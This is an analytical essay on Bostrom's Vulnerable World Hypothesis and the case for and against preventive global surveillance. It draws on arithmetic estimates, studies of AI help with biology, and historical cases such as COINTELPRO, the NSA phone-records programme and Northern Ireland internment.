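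Bostrom calls the people in the third step the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. Their motives might include ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. With 8 billion people in the world, one in a million is 8,000. Without knowing of one another, they could reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths if each killed 150,000 people, which is near the upper estimates of the death toll at Hiroshima.

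The fourth step claims only that each remedy fails in some cases. Stopping invention everywhere would, in Bostrom's view, be a catastrophe in itself. Secrecy can't stop other scientists from making the same discovery. Controls on materials work for plutonium but not for glass, and punishment doesn't deter people who expect to die. Any of these measures might still be the best answer to a particular danger. A reader who is content to deal with dangers one at a time can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, which follows only if people need a protection that works against nearly every danger.

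The conclusion is also modest. Bostrom claims only a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He adds that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he thinks are already well known, and offers no overall verdict. When he presented the idea in 2019, Oxford's student newspaper, *Cherwell*, ran the story under the headline "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor". He told the paper that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The misreading is understandable, since he writes in the list of policy implications at the front of the article that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

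### Dangers that watching individuals wouldn't stop

Easy weapons are only one of the four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom describes, and surveillance of individuals does much less for the others.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (type 1) | A few people out of billions choose to attack | Yes, if police can spot the preparations in time |
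| "Safe first strike" (type 2a) | Whichever state attacks first survives, so each is afraid to wait | Hardly, because governments are the danger |
| "Worse global warming" (type 2b) | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage for ordinary gain | Seldom, because governments can punish polluters afterwards but must first agree on the rules |
| "Surprising strangelets" (type 0) | A physics experiment that everyone thought safe destroys the planet | No, because nobody knows there is anything to look for |

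Accidents of the last kind could happen. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not add to the explosion. Constant surveillance of the scientists would have revealed no bad intent, because they had made an honest mistake.

Surveillance could do harm when the danger is a first strike. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Better monitoring might make disarmament treaties easier to verify, but he thinks stronger control at home is at least as likely to make such wars more probable.

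The argument requires global governance as well as policing. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, send inspectors to check, and compel reluctant states to watch their own citizens. Bostrom compares a country that refused, even to protect a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He accepts that, for this argument, the authority needn't be legitimate, and that a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

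### A monitor around every neck

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intense surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software analyses the video and sound in real time to classify hand movements and nearby objects. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to show more, and can send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors installed. The cameras can see what people type, so encryption doesn't prevent the monitoring.

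The names are deliberately Orwellian, but the imagined system has some protections, such as blurring intimate body parts and hiding faces until an investigation requires them. Both software and people watch the officers. In a variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens view each suspicious clip with the identities removed, and the authorities receive it only if at least 10 of them think it needs investigating.

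Bostrom writes that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The price is a supposition, not an estimate, and he doesn't say which measure of GDP he means. In 2019, monitoring the world's 7.7 billion or so people at that price would have cost roughly $1.08 trillion, or 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion). The claim holds for that year only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By that measure world GDP was around $135 trillion and the cost about 0.8 per cent. Purchasing power parity would be a fair way to count the wages of local officers but a poor one for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere. World GDP at market rates has since grown to about $117 trillion, so monitoring 8.2 billion people at $140 each would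 now cost just under 1 per cent even by that measure.

The budget would also have to cover staff. Suppose that at any moment the software passes the feed of one wearer in 1,000 to an officer. With 8 billion wearers, 8 million officers would have to be on duty around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so the system would need some 34 million staff, and paying each of them $33,000 a year would use up the entire budget. The cost therefore depends heavily on how often the software passes on a feed. Bostrom expects large savings, because a working system would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and much of the cost of courts and prisons.

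### Detaining people at a 1 per cent risk

A frightened government without such a system might try something cruder. Bostrom mentions locking up anyone who, according to a set of unreliable indicators, has a greater than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He also predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. These are guesses about what governments and voters would do, and he recommends neither policy.

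Both figures imply almost the same trade-off. Under the threshold rule explained earlier, an official who sets the threshold at 1 per cent considers missing a plotter 99 times as bad as detaining an innocent person. An official who is only just willing to detain a hundred innocent people to stop one plotter considers missing one 100 times as bad.

These ratios are strangely low for the destruction of a city. If a plotter would kill 150,000 people, and detaining an innocent person were as bad as one death, the threshold for detention would be a risk of about one in 150,000. The average person's risk in this example is one in a million, so officials should lock up anyone at least about seven times as risky as average, which might include a large share of the world's angry young men. Hardly anyone would accept that, even to save cities. But the rule compares detention only with doing nothing,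 and some third option is usually better than both. Bostrom suggests two in his notes: keeping suspects away from dangerous equipment, and making only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear the tags.

Worldwide, detaining a hundred innocent people for every plotter would mean detaining 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent people. To keep to that ratio, the authorities would have to catch every plotter while wrongly flagging only one harmless person in 10,000. A system that wrongly flagged one in 100, like the one in the earlier example of a city of a million, would imprison 80 million innocent people. Even the more accurate system would keep to the ratio only if its mistakes totalled no more than 800,000. If it reassessed everyone each year and made new mistakes each time, it would imprison millions of innocent people within a decade.

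No known method comes close to this. Chicago's police were trying to predict a much more common kind of violence, and their list still missed nearly all of the next year's homicide victims. A system of tags might do better because it would look for preparations, which are easier to recognise than intentions. If the only choices are watching people and predicting what they will do, that is a good reason to prefer watching them.

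### Whether the world is vulnerable

The second premise is the hardest to test. Nielsen calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He assumed something like this for most of his life but now has doubts, and he complains that many technologists treat it as obvious and won't discuss it.

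The two hypotheses aren't exact opposites, because Nielsen's is about the end of civilisation, while Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. A technology that was bound to kill two billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be consistent with both.

The best evidence for a friendly world is that civilisation has survived a great many inventions, but this record offers limited reassurance about future ones. Suppose that inventions are random draws, and that before the first draw every possible share of black balls was equally likely. After n draws without a black ball, the chance of drawing none in the next n is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), or just over a half. The chance of disaster before the number of inventions doubled would therefore be nearly a half. Someone who thinks that black balls may not exist at all would put the risk lower, while someone who thinks that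 inventions are becoming more powerful would put it higher.

Nielsen also shows how a possible disaster could stay hidden until people know enough to cause it. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium dust. Nothing burns there in ordinary conditions, so its inhabitants would find the idea of a great fire absurd. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a spark, and the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example doesn't depend much on them.

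On Earth the likeliest candidate is probably biology, because a disease spreads by itself. AI could bring such a weapon within reach of more people by supplying knowledge that they lack. The evidence that it does so is mixed:

- In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan imaginary attacks. Teams with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly more workable plans than teams with the internet alone.
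- Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's model o3 got 43.8 per cent right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.
- Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 beginners a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

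In mid-2025, AI could provide expert knowledge but couldn't reliably give a beginner an expert's practical skill. Access to that knowledge strengthens the second premise somewhat, because lacking it used to be a barrier too. The reassuring results may not hold for today's models, which are much better than the ones in these experiments. But none of the three tested whether anyone could make a weapon capable of devastating civilisation, which is what the premise requires.

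In *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, a Gulan Media interview available by February 2026, Bostrom was asked whether the world is already vulnerable. He said that AI and biotechnology are "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilisation, but gave no evidence for this. He also said that people might misuse AI to create weapons of mass destruction or to run totalitarian regimes. Under his 2019 argument, governments would accept a greater risk of totalitarianism to reduce the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

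### How many people would do it

The third premise may exaggerate how many people want mass destruction. Most terrorists want something that a ruined world couldn't give them, such as territory or a change of government. A few groups have tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom cites al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. But Aum had money, laboratories and trained scientists and still failed to make a biological weapon that worked. People who want to kill everyone may rarely have the patience and skill to do it. That protects people only while mass destruction requires skill, and the second premise assumes a technology that requires very little.

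Airline pilots provide a rough check on the figure of one in a million, because any of them could kill a planeload of people, and themselves, by crashing on purpose. Investigators concluded that pilots did this in Namibia in 2013 and in the French Alps in 2015. The world has only a few hundred thousand airline pilots, so the rate is well above one in a million, even though airlines screen them. However, a pilot who is willing to kill himself and 149 others, as in the French Alps crash, doesn't necessarily want to kill a billion people.

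The exact size of the apocalyptic residual may matter less than critics think. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to cause devastation. It might be one, ten, a hundred or a thousand, and he treats each of these scales as about equally likely.

The estimate can be reproduced by assuming 8,000 willing attackers and considering only technologies with which 8,000 or fewer could cause devastation. If n attackers remain free, the chance that they are enough to cause devastation is log n / log 8,000.

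| Attackers still free | How this might come about | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Half of them change their minds | 92% |
| 800 | The original estimate was ten times too high | 74% |
| 400 | Perfect policing everywhere except in countries with 5% of the world's people | 67% |
| 80 | Police everywhere stop 99% of attackers | 49% |
| 8 | Police everywhere stop 99.9% of attackers | 23% |

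The percentages are rough, since they rest on a guess about technologies that don't exist, but they help explain why Bostrom insists on extremely reliable policing in every country. They also show how hard that would be to achieve. A worldwide system that stopped 99 of every 100 attackers would be better than any police force in history, and it would still leave about half of the risk in place.

Surveillance might also create more of the attackers it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, though a novel isn't evidence for it. But by the arithmetic above, doubling the number of attackers would raise the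 risk by only about 8 per cent, and even moderately effective surveillance would prevent more than that. The effect would be a serious objection to surveillance that oppressed people without stopping many attacks.

### Finding dangerous technologies in advance

Ćirković also thinks that Bostrom gives up too quickly on steering technology. If people could identify catastrophic technologies in advance, they could avoid developing them. He proposes a map of possible technologies and how each depends on others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. A good mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts in a car does and which ones tend to fail. With a similar overview of technology, governments could restrict a few dangerous lines of research and leave the rest alone.

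Ćirković considers the obvious objection that the space of possible technologies is far too complex to map. The worst dangers might work through society, for example if advances in neurotechnology distorted public debate, and these would be even harder to foresee. He replies that experts have often declared something impossible shortly before somebody did it, and that sceptics should bear the burden of proof. This isn't very convincing, because people easily forget the many predictions of impossibility that turned out right. Moreover, mechanics learn from cars that people designed and that have already broken down thousands of times, but nobody has that kind of experience with technologies that don't exist.

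A partial map is more realistic, and Bostrom favours using one. He advises scientists not to work on laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they protect against. But even a partial map could help people who want to do harm. In a story Nielsen retells, the American weapons designer Ted Taylor told a journalist that one way to make a crude atomic bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview worked out a design from Taylor's list of the main ingredients, without being told how to put them together.

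### Vaccines, masks and controls on DNA

Whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on existing defences. As Nielsen points out, a germ causes a pandemic only if people's immune systems can't cope with it, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building rules. Vaccines, protective equipment and clean indoor air could similarly make biological weapons less dangerous. In terms of the table, if a defence cut the deaths from each attack to a tenth, devastation would take ten times as many attackers. That would reduce the risk as much as removing nine out of ten attackers, without requiring surveillance.

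Defences also have a weakness, because they have to protect billions of people from a disease that an attacker needs to release only once. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. That was extraordinarily fast, but many poor countries then waited another year or more for enough doses. Masks and air filters have an advantage because people can stockpile and install them before anyone knows which disease is coming.

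Someone defending Bostrom could reply that a technology counts as a type 1 vulnerability only if it leads to devastation by default, so a disease that vaccines and masks can contain was never one. This is true by definition, but it also means that as defences improve, fewer technologies meet the definition and the case for universal surveillance weakens.

Controls on DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, would work at an earlier stage. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should provide it as a service, so that not just anyone could buy a machine. He also proposes background checks for staff in certain laboratories, stricter identity checks on customers, and better protection for whistleblowers. These measures would also involve surveillance, but of far fewer people. If a million people worldwide had access to the dangerous equipment,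 a system that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag 100 innocent people, compared with 800,000 if it monitored everyone in the world. Investigators could look into 100 cases properly without locking anyone up.

Bostrom recommends starting with measures like these but warns that they cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. A new technique that at first needs a specialist laboratory may within several years become easy enough to use at home. Controls on laboratories would then no longer help, although the delay might give others time to develop a vaccine.

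Universal surveillance would not stop every kind of attack. Bostrom admits that its success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from harmless activity. If someone could build a bomb at home in an afternoon, an officer would have to notice and send police across a city within hours. In the story about Szilard, passing a current through a piece of metal might take seconds, and electricians do it every day. At the other extreme, controls on laboratories and suppliers have a good chance of stopping an attack that needs rare equipment and months of work. Watching everyone would add the most between these extremes, against weapons whose ingredients are easy to get but whose preparation is slow and looks different from harmless activity. Nobody knows how many future weapons, if any, will be of that kind.

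## The argument that preventive surveillance would itself lead to tyranny

A weapon that only universal surveillance could stop may never exist, but Bostrom thinks that if governments wait for one to appear before building a surveillance system, they could be too late. His critics fear that a system built in advance would be available to the first ruler willing to misuse it. Both could be right, in which case the choice depends on which danger is greater.

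### Building before the danger appears

Bostrom imagines a biology laboratory publishing a paper in a leading journal. A week later, a blogger explains how anybody could use the result to kill huge numbers of people. Governments might then have days or even hours to respond, but a reliable system for monitoring everyone would take many years to build. He also doubts that a clear danger makes governments act quickly. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers knew nuclear war could destroy them at any time, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

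Bostrom's compromise is to install the cameras and software early but use them fully only in an emergency. A standby system would still miss an attack that was itself the first sign of danger. It might also fail when switched on because, as Bostrom notes, some design flaws show up only after a period of normal operation. The software also has to observe a lot of innocent behaviour to learn to distinguish it from a threat, so a system that had to be very reliable could not spend much time switched off.

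Bostrom quotes the best-known objection to keeping surveillance on standby. Julian Sanchez, then a researcher at the Cato Institute, made it in June 2013 while arguing against the NSA's collection of phone records. He imagined a law that put cameras in every home but let the police activate them only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed the law for years, he argued, the cameras would be hard to remove. They would also be "too potent a tool of control" if they passed to people acting out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment.

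Bostrom uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for the danger that a system of control built for good ends is ready for use by whoever next takes charge of it. The phrase is also the title of a 2013 Salon article that praised Sanchez's post. The risk adds up over time. If each new government had only a one in 500 chance of turning the cameras on its opponents, and elections were held every four years, the chance that at least one government would do so within a century would be about 5 per cent.

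Rules against misuse are weaker when nobody outside the government can see what it is doing. In Cato Unbound's *Rules and Architectures* (2014), Sanchez discusses six countries whose governments demanded direct access to Vodafone's phone network to tap calls without involving the company. Direct access is fast and secret, but it means the company would not notice if a hundred taps became a million. Bostrom hopes that engineers could design a system that runs only with the permission of several independent parties, though he leaves open how likely they are to succeed.

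He also argues that building early might make tyranny less likely. After a terrible attack, a frightened government may build a surveillance system anyway, in a hurry and with few safeguards. A careful project begun in calmer times could make that system unnecessary. American experience gives this some support. David Medine chaired a federal board that reviewed the NSA's phone-records programme. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), he recounts that the programme began on the president's authority alone, soon after the September 11 attacks. A court did not approve it until 2006.

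But this argument works only if a hasty system is fairly likely. If a carefully built system has a 2 per cent chance of ending in tyranny and a hasty one has a 10 per cent chance, building the careful one reduces the risk only if the chance of getting a hasty one otherwise is more than one in five. The argument also assumes that a frightened government would leave the careful system's safeguards in place, even though it could abolish a warrant requirement much faster than it could install a billion cameras.

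### Comparing the two risks

An inequality makes the disagreement clearer. Let C be the amount by which the system reduces the probability of catastrophe, and T the amount by which it raises the probability of permanent tyranny. Let D be how bad the catastrophe would be and P how bad the tyranny would be. A government should build the system only if:

C × D > T × P

Passing this test isn't enough to justify building the system, because the test leaves out drawbacks such as expense and the chilling effect. T has to account for any hastily built system that the project would prevent, so it could be negative. T also has to account for Bostrom's point that a well-run system might inspire others with fewer democratic safeguards.

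The table gives two sets of invented numbers for the coming century. In both, tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe (D is 1 and P is 2), and the system halves the risk of catastrophe, roughly the same reduction as from stopping 99 per cent of attackers in the earlier calculation.

| Assumptions | Catastrophe risk without the system | C | T | C × D | T × P | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
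| Dangerous technology, strong institutions | 10% | 5 points | 1 point | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Safer technology, weak institutions | 2% | 1 point | 3 points | 1 | 6 | No |

Neither set is absurd, and no existing evidence can settle which is closer to the truth. Some people would put T much higher than either. Caplan's guesses imply that going from many countries to one would raise the risk of a lasting world tyranny by about 25 percentage points, although over a thousand years. Someone who accepted that, and who thought universal surveillance required a world government, would want the surveillance to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 50 percentage points.

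The answer also depends on how long the tyranny lasts. Suppose humanity would lose the equivalent of 50 good years in the catastrophe, and half the value of each year under tyranny. In a 40-year tyranny, about as long as East Germany existed, it would lose 20 good years, which is less than in the catastrophe. In a 1,000-year tyranny it would lose 500, or ten times as much as in the catastrophe, so P would be 10 instead of 2. Building would then be a mistake even with dangerous technology and strong institutions, because T × P would be 10 and C × D would still be 5.

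Bostrom accepts that a bad world government might last indefinitely, because it could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way to live. He also says that rulers with an AI police force and robot workers could kill much of their own population without causing a revolt or an economic collapse. He adds that such rulers would usually have less reason to do so, since they could stay in power without killing and would be rich enough to keep everyone in comfort.

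Catastrophes can also be permanent. One that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation would leave most people alive and able to rebuild, but a disease that killed everyone would end humanity's future. Extinction would be worse than any tyranny under which people still had lives worth living.

Permanence is also a reason to delay, because a government that waits can still build the system next year but may never be able to get rid of it once it exists. Bostrom replies that delay can be just as final if the weapon arrives first. With the more dangerous technology in the table, and the risk spread evenly over the century, waiting ten years would give up about half a percentage point of protection. That loss might be worth accepting to learn whether safeguards work or whether vaccines make the system unnecessary, but not if the danger was growing quickly.

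### Whether repression creates attackers

Surveillance might reduce the risk of catastrophe less than its designers expect if oppressive rule radicalises people. Ćirković proposes such an effect, which he names the Ye Wenjie effect, and warns of a vicious circle in which more surveillance creates more attackers. He recommends trying to deradicalise them, and hopes that people who began by opposing tyranny will still have a moral sense to appeal to.

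Even the novel behind the name offers mixed support, since Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire whose environmental ideology turned him against humanity. Real conflicts are better evidence. In August 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began to intern suspected IRA members without trial, a clear case of preventive control. Soldiers seized more than 300 people on the first day, often acting on outdated information, and violence rose sharply.

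Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures, including internment, in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (2009). The risk of new attacks fell significantly after only one of them, a large military operation in 1972. Overall, the results fitted the idea that harsh measures provoke a backlash better than the idea that they deter attacks.

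The IRA, however, wanted a united Ireland, and repression may create many such rebels but hardly any attackers who want to end civilisation. And if surveillance stopped 99 of every 100 attackers, fewer would remain free than at the start unless repression multiplied their number by at least 100.

### Who declares the emergency

The value of T depends partly on who gets to say that humanity is in danger. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, approach this through securitisation theory, which holds that leaders can take emergency measures that normal politics would not allow if they persuade people that something they value faces a threat to its survival. The thing under threat has usually been a nation, and Hobson and Corry ask what would happen if it were all of humanity.

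Critics of preventive surveillance argue that nobody can speak for humanity, and they expect powerful states to claim to do so while passing off their own interests as everyone's. They point out that people have committed much violence in the name of humanity and civilisation, sometimes against those the perpetrators refused to count as fully human. They fear that a "global security elite" would run the new emergency measures and that existing inequalities between countries would determine who belonged to it.

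Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a set of conditions that might one day lead to harm. They credit Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp with showing that Bostrom, by blurring the two, proposes exceptional measures against the mere possibility of a threat. Emergency powers are supposed to end when the threat does, but the possibility that someone will invent a terrible weapon never goes away. Even ordinary emergencies can be hard to end. American presidents kept renewing the national emergency declared after the September 11 attacks for more than twenty years.

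Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the danger. Bostrom also says the system needs to suppress only acts that a very large majority of people condemn. A pandemic could kill billions of people regardless of who had defined "humanity".

Majority agreement is a weaker limit than it sounds, because a majority can agree on what to forbid and still have no say over whom officials suspect of preparing it. Nearly everyone condemns terrorism, but the Chinese authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining people in Xinjiang whom they didn't accuse of planning any violence. Hobson and Corry don't show that the dangers are exaggerated or say how else to deal with them, but they give a good reason to expect a larger T if the people who run the system also decide when the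 emergency is over.

### Whether a watched society can change its mind

A government could do lasting harm by enforcing its laws too well, even if it never persecuted its opponents. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, who carried out the Wikipedia study, predict systems that notice every offence, even littering and jaywalking, and fine the offender immediately. Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle, has said approvingly that "citizens will be on their best behavior" under constant recording. But Schneier and Penney think this obedience would stop societies from correcting their moral mistakes.

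Schneier and Penney give the examples of same-sex relationships and marijuana. Both were once illegal and widely thought immoral. Many people came to see them as acceptable while they were still illegal, and then the law changed. Schneier and Penney argue that this required a counterculture willing to experiment. If surveillance had caught or deterred everyone inclined to break the law, the public would have had no examples that could change its mind.

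The claim that progress becomes "impossible" to the extent that surveillance chills such experiments goes too far. East Germany stopped punishing consensual sex between adult men in 1968, a year before West Germany did. In 1988 it voted for an equal age of consent, which the rest of Germany did not get until 1994. Both changes came while the Stasi was spying on gay activists. But officials and judges could make these changes without waiting for a public movement, which would have found it much harder to organise under such surveillance.

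Strict enforcement might even speed up some reforms. When Ulysses Grant became president in 1869, he said he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. That might work for an unreasonable speed limit, because enforcing it would annoy most voters. It would do little to repeal a law that punishes a small and unpopular minority, because most voters would never notice the punishment.

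A system that looked only for weapons of mass destruction would leave gay couples and marijuana smokers alone, so Schneier and Penney's objection applies to it only if its uses expand or people fear they will. But Bostrom's plan already includes some expansion, since police would also use the monitoring against ordinary crime.

### The FBI's campaign against dissent

In 1956 the FBI began a secret counterintelligence programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt the American Communist Party, which had ties to the Soviet Union. By 1968 the bureau had extended it to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black political organisations and student radicals. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people sacked and stirred up conflict between rival groups. In a related campaign in 1964, the FBI sent Martin Luther King secret recordings of his private life, along with a letter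 that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

The public found out about the FBI's COINTELPRO programme because burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and mailed copies to newspapers. The bureau ended the programme the next month. In 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church reported that the FBI had approved 2,370 actions under the programme, which it called "a sophisticated vigilante operation". The FBI had hoped to prevent violence by stopping dangerous groups from growing and dangerous ideas from spreading.

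The Church Committee also found surveillance that continued long after its justification had gone. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether communists controlled it, even though an early report had found that it tended to avoid them. Politicians also used the bureau. At the 1964 Democratic convention, an FBI squad sent President Johnson's staff reports on civil rights activists' plans. This resembles what Sanchez fears, because each new president inherited the bureau's files, informers and wiretaps along with its legitimate work.

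It is harder to say how much violence the FBI prevented. Some former officials defended the operations against the Klan, whose members had committed bombings and murders. The committee also cited government auditors who had studied the bureau's domestic intelligence work in 1974, after COINTELPRO had ended. Only 1.3 per cent of about 17,500 investigations of individuals led to a conviction. The FBI learned of some activity in advance in about 2 per cent of the investigations. That figure included legal activities, though advance warning of bombings in 2 per cent of cases might have been a good return.

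### The NSA's phone records

The NSA's phone-records programme was much closer to a system on standby. Some American phone companies gave the agency nearly all their call records every day, and it kept them for five years. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. According to Medine, analysts could start a search only from a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could then follow its contacts through three steps, or "hops".

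These limits still allowed the agency to look at a great many people. If each phone number has 75 contacts and none overlap, a single search reaches 5,625 numbers at the second hop and about 422,000 at the third. The NSA searched from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, but 300 such searches would reach about 127 million others. Real contacts overlap, so the true total would have been lower.

After Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, officials listed 54 terrorism cases in which they said it or Section 702 surveillance had helped. Only 12 involved the phone records. Medine's agency, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, examined all 12 with access to classified files. He told Congress in 2014 that the board had not found "a single instance" involving a threat to the United States in which the programme changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme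 had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, in the al-Shabab donation case, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

One of the 12 was a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009. Defenders of the programme said it had exposed the plotter, Najibullah Zazi. But Sanchez pointed out for the Cato Institute that, according to the public record, Zazi had written to an al-Qaeda email account already under surveillance. The board found that the phone records supplied only a previously unknown phone number for an accomplice the FBI had already identified.

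Officials also claimed that the programme could have prevented the September 11 attacks, because one of the hijackers had made calls from San Diego to a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen. The board replied that the NSA already knew the Yemeni number and could have asked phone companies for records of calls to and from it without collecting everyone else's.

Two of the board's five members opposed shutting the programme down without an adequate replacement. One argued that its main benefit was having the records ready, and that this benefit might not show until the next large plot. Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. This is Bostrom's standby argument applied to a real system. The majority answered that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot or of two failed bombings, one on an airliner and the other in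 Times Square.

The evidence of function creep is mixed. The board found repeated breaches of the rules but no significant intentional misuse, and no evidence that the NSA had used the records against political opponents. Other agencies reportedly wanted the NSA's data for cases involving drugs, money laundering and even copyright, and the NSA mostly refused. The FBI had a worse record with its own powers to demand phone records. Sanchez cites the Justice Department's inspector general, who found "widespread and serious" misuse, including improper access to journalists' records.

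Surveillance expanded most through the government's reading of the law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the FBI to obtain records relevant to an investigation, and the government used it to justify collecting records about nearly everyone. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) concluded that Section 215 had never authorised the programme and that the programme also conflicted with another federal law. *Statement of Julian Sanchez* (2013), given to the Senate, describes a wider pattern that begins with a power most people understand to be broad but limited to particular cases.

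Sanchez's prediction that such a system would be hard to dismantle was only partly right. Congress voted in 2015 to end bulk collection and leave the records with the phone companies. The NSA stopped using the replacement system in 2019, and Congress let the legal authority lapse the following year. A democracy can therefore dismantle a surveillance system, at least when the system has produced few results. But bulk collection lasted about 14 years, and a proper public debate began only after a leak.

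### Systems that look only for weapons

The NSA's poor results are weak evidence of how well surveillance would work against weapons of mass destruction. If someone attempts such an attack once a century on average, the chance of no attempt in any 12-year period is about 89 per cent, so a perfect system would probably have prevented no more attacks than a useless one. Phone records are also a poor way to detect someone growing a virus in a garage, whereas the cameras that Bostrom imagines might reveal it.

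The FBI's COINTELPRO targeted a political party from the start, so it doesn't show that a search for weapons would turn into a search for dissidents. It is also famous because it was an abuse, and the Senate has little reason to investigate a system that is used only for its intended purpose. For example, international inspectors have checked civilian nuclear plants for decades without becoming a political police force.

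Weapons inspections in Iraq are a more worrying example, because a mission with a narrow purpose still gave a powerful state an opportunity to spy. In the 1990s a United Nations commission searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The revelations helped to discredit the commission, and the UN replaced it that December.

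Neither of the American programmes led to tyranny. Voters could still remove the presidents who benefited from the FBI's work, and Congress could still end the NSA's bulk collection. These cases make some abuse of a future system seem likely, but they can't be used to estimate T, the added risk of a tyranny that nobody can end. They also come from a time when abuse required much more labour. FBI agents had to plan each operation and write each anonymous letter. The bureau approved 2,370 operations in 15 years, or about three a week, and a language model could draft that many in an afternoon.

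## When it is justified to act before a harm occurs

Someone who condemns COINTELPRO, the FBI's campaign against dissent, would probably still want police to stop a man carrying a bomb into a station, even though he hasn't hurt anybody yet. So the objection to COINTELPRO must involve more than the FBI acting early. The two cases differ in how likely and how grave the harm was, how soon it would come, whether anyone intended it, and whether milder means would have stopped it.

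The bomber meets all these conditions, but most real threats meet only some. Lawyers and philosophers disagree, for example, about whether acting early is justified when the harm would be very grave but is unlikely, or when the intention is clear but the harm is far off.

The condition that the harm be near is the hardest to justify, because a death next year is as bad as a death tomorrow. Nearness seems to matter mainly as evidence that the other conditions are met. An attacker who is about to fire has probably made up his mind, and nobody has time to persuade him. But suppose a kidnapper tells his hostage on Monday that he will kill her on Friday, and Monday is her only chance to knock him out and escape. Hardly anyone would tell her to wait. If she is right to act, the last chance to prevent the harm has to be near, rather than the harm itself. Governments can abuse this version, because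 officials can claim years before a harm that they have almost no time left to prevent it.

### What the law requires before the state confines someone

Criminal law lets the state act before a harm occurs, but usually not long before. To convict someone of an attempted crime, English prosecutors must prove that the person intended to commit it and did something that went beyond mere preparation. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher found a man in a school's lavatory block. The man's rucksack, found nearby, contained a kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because he had not yet approached any pupil.

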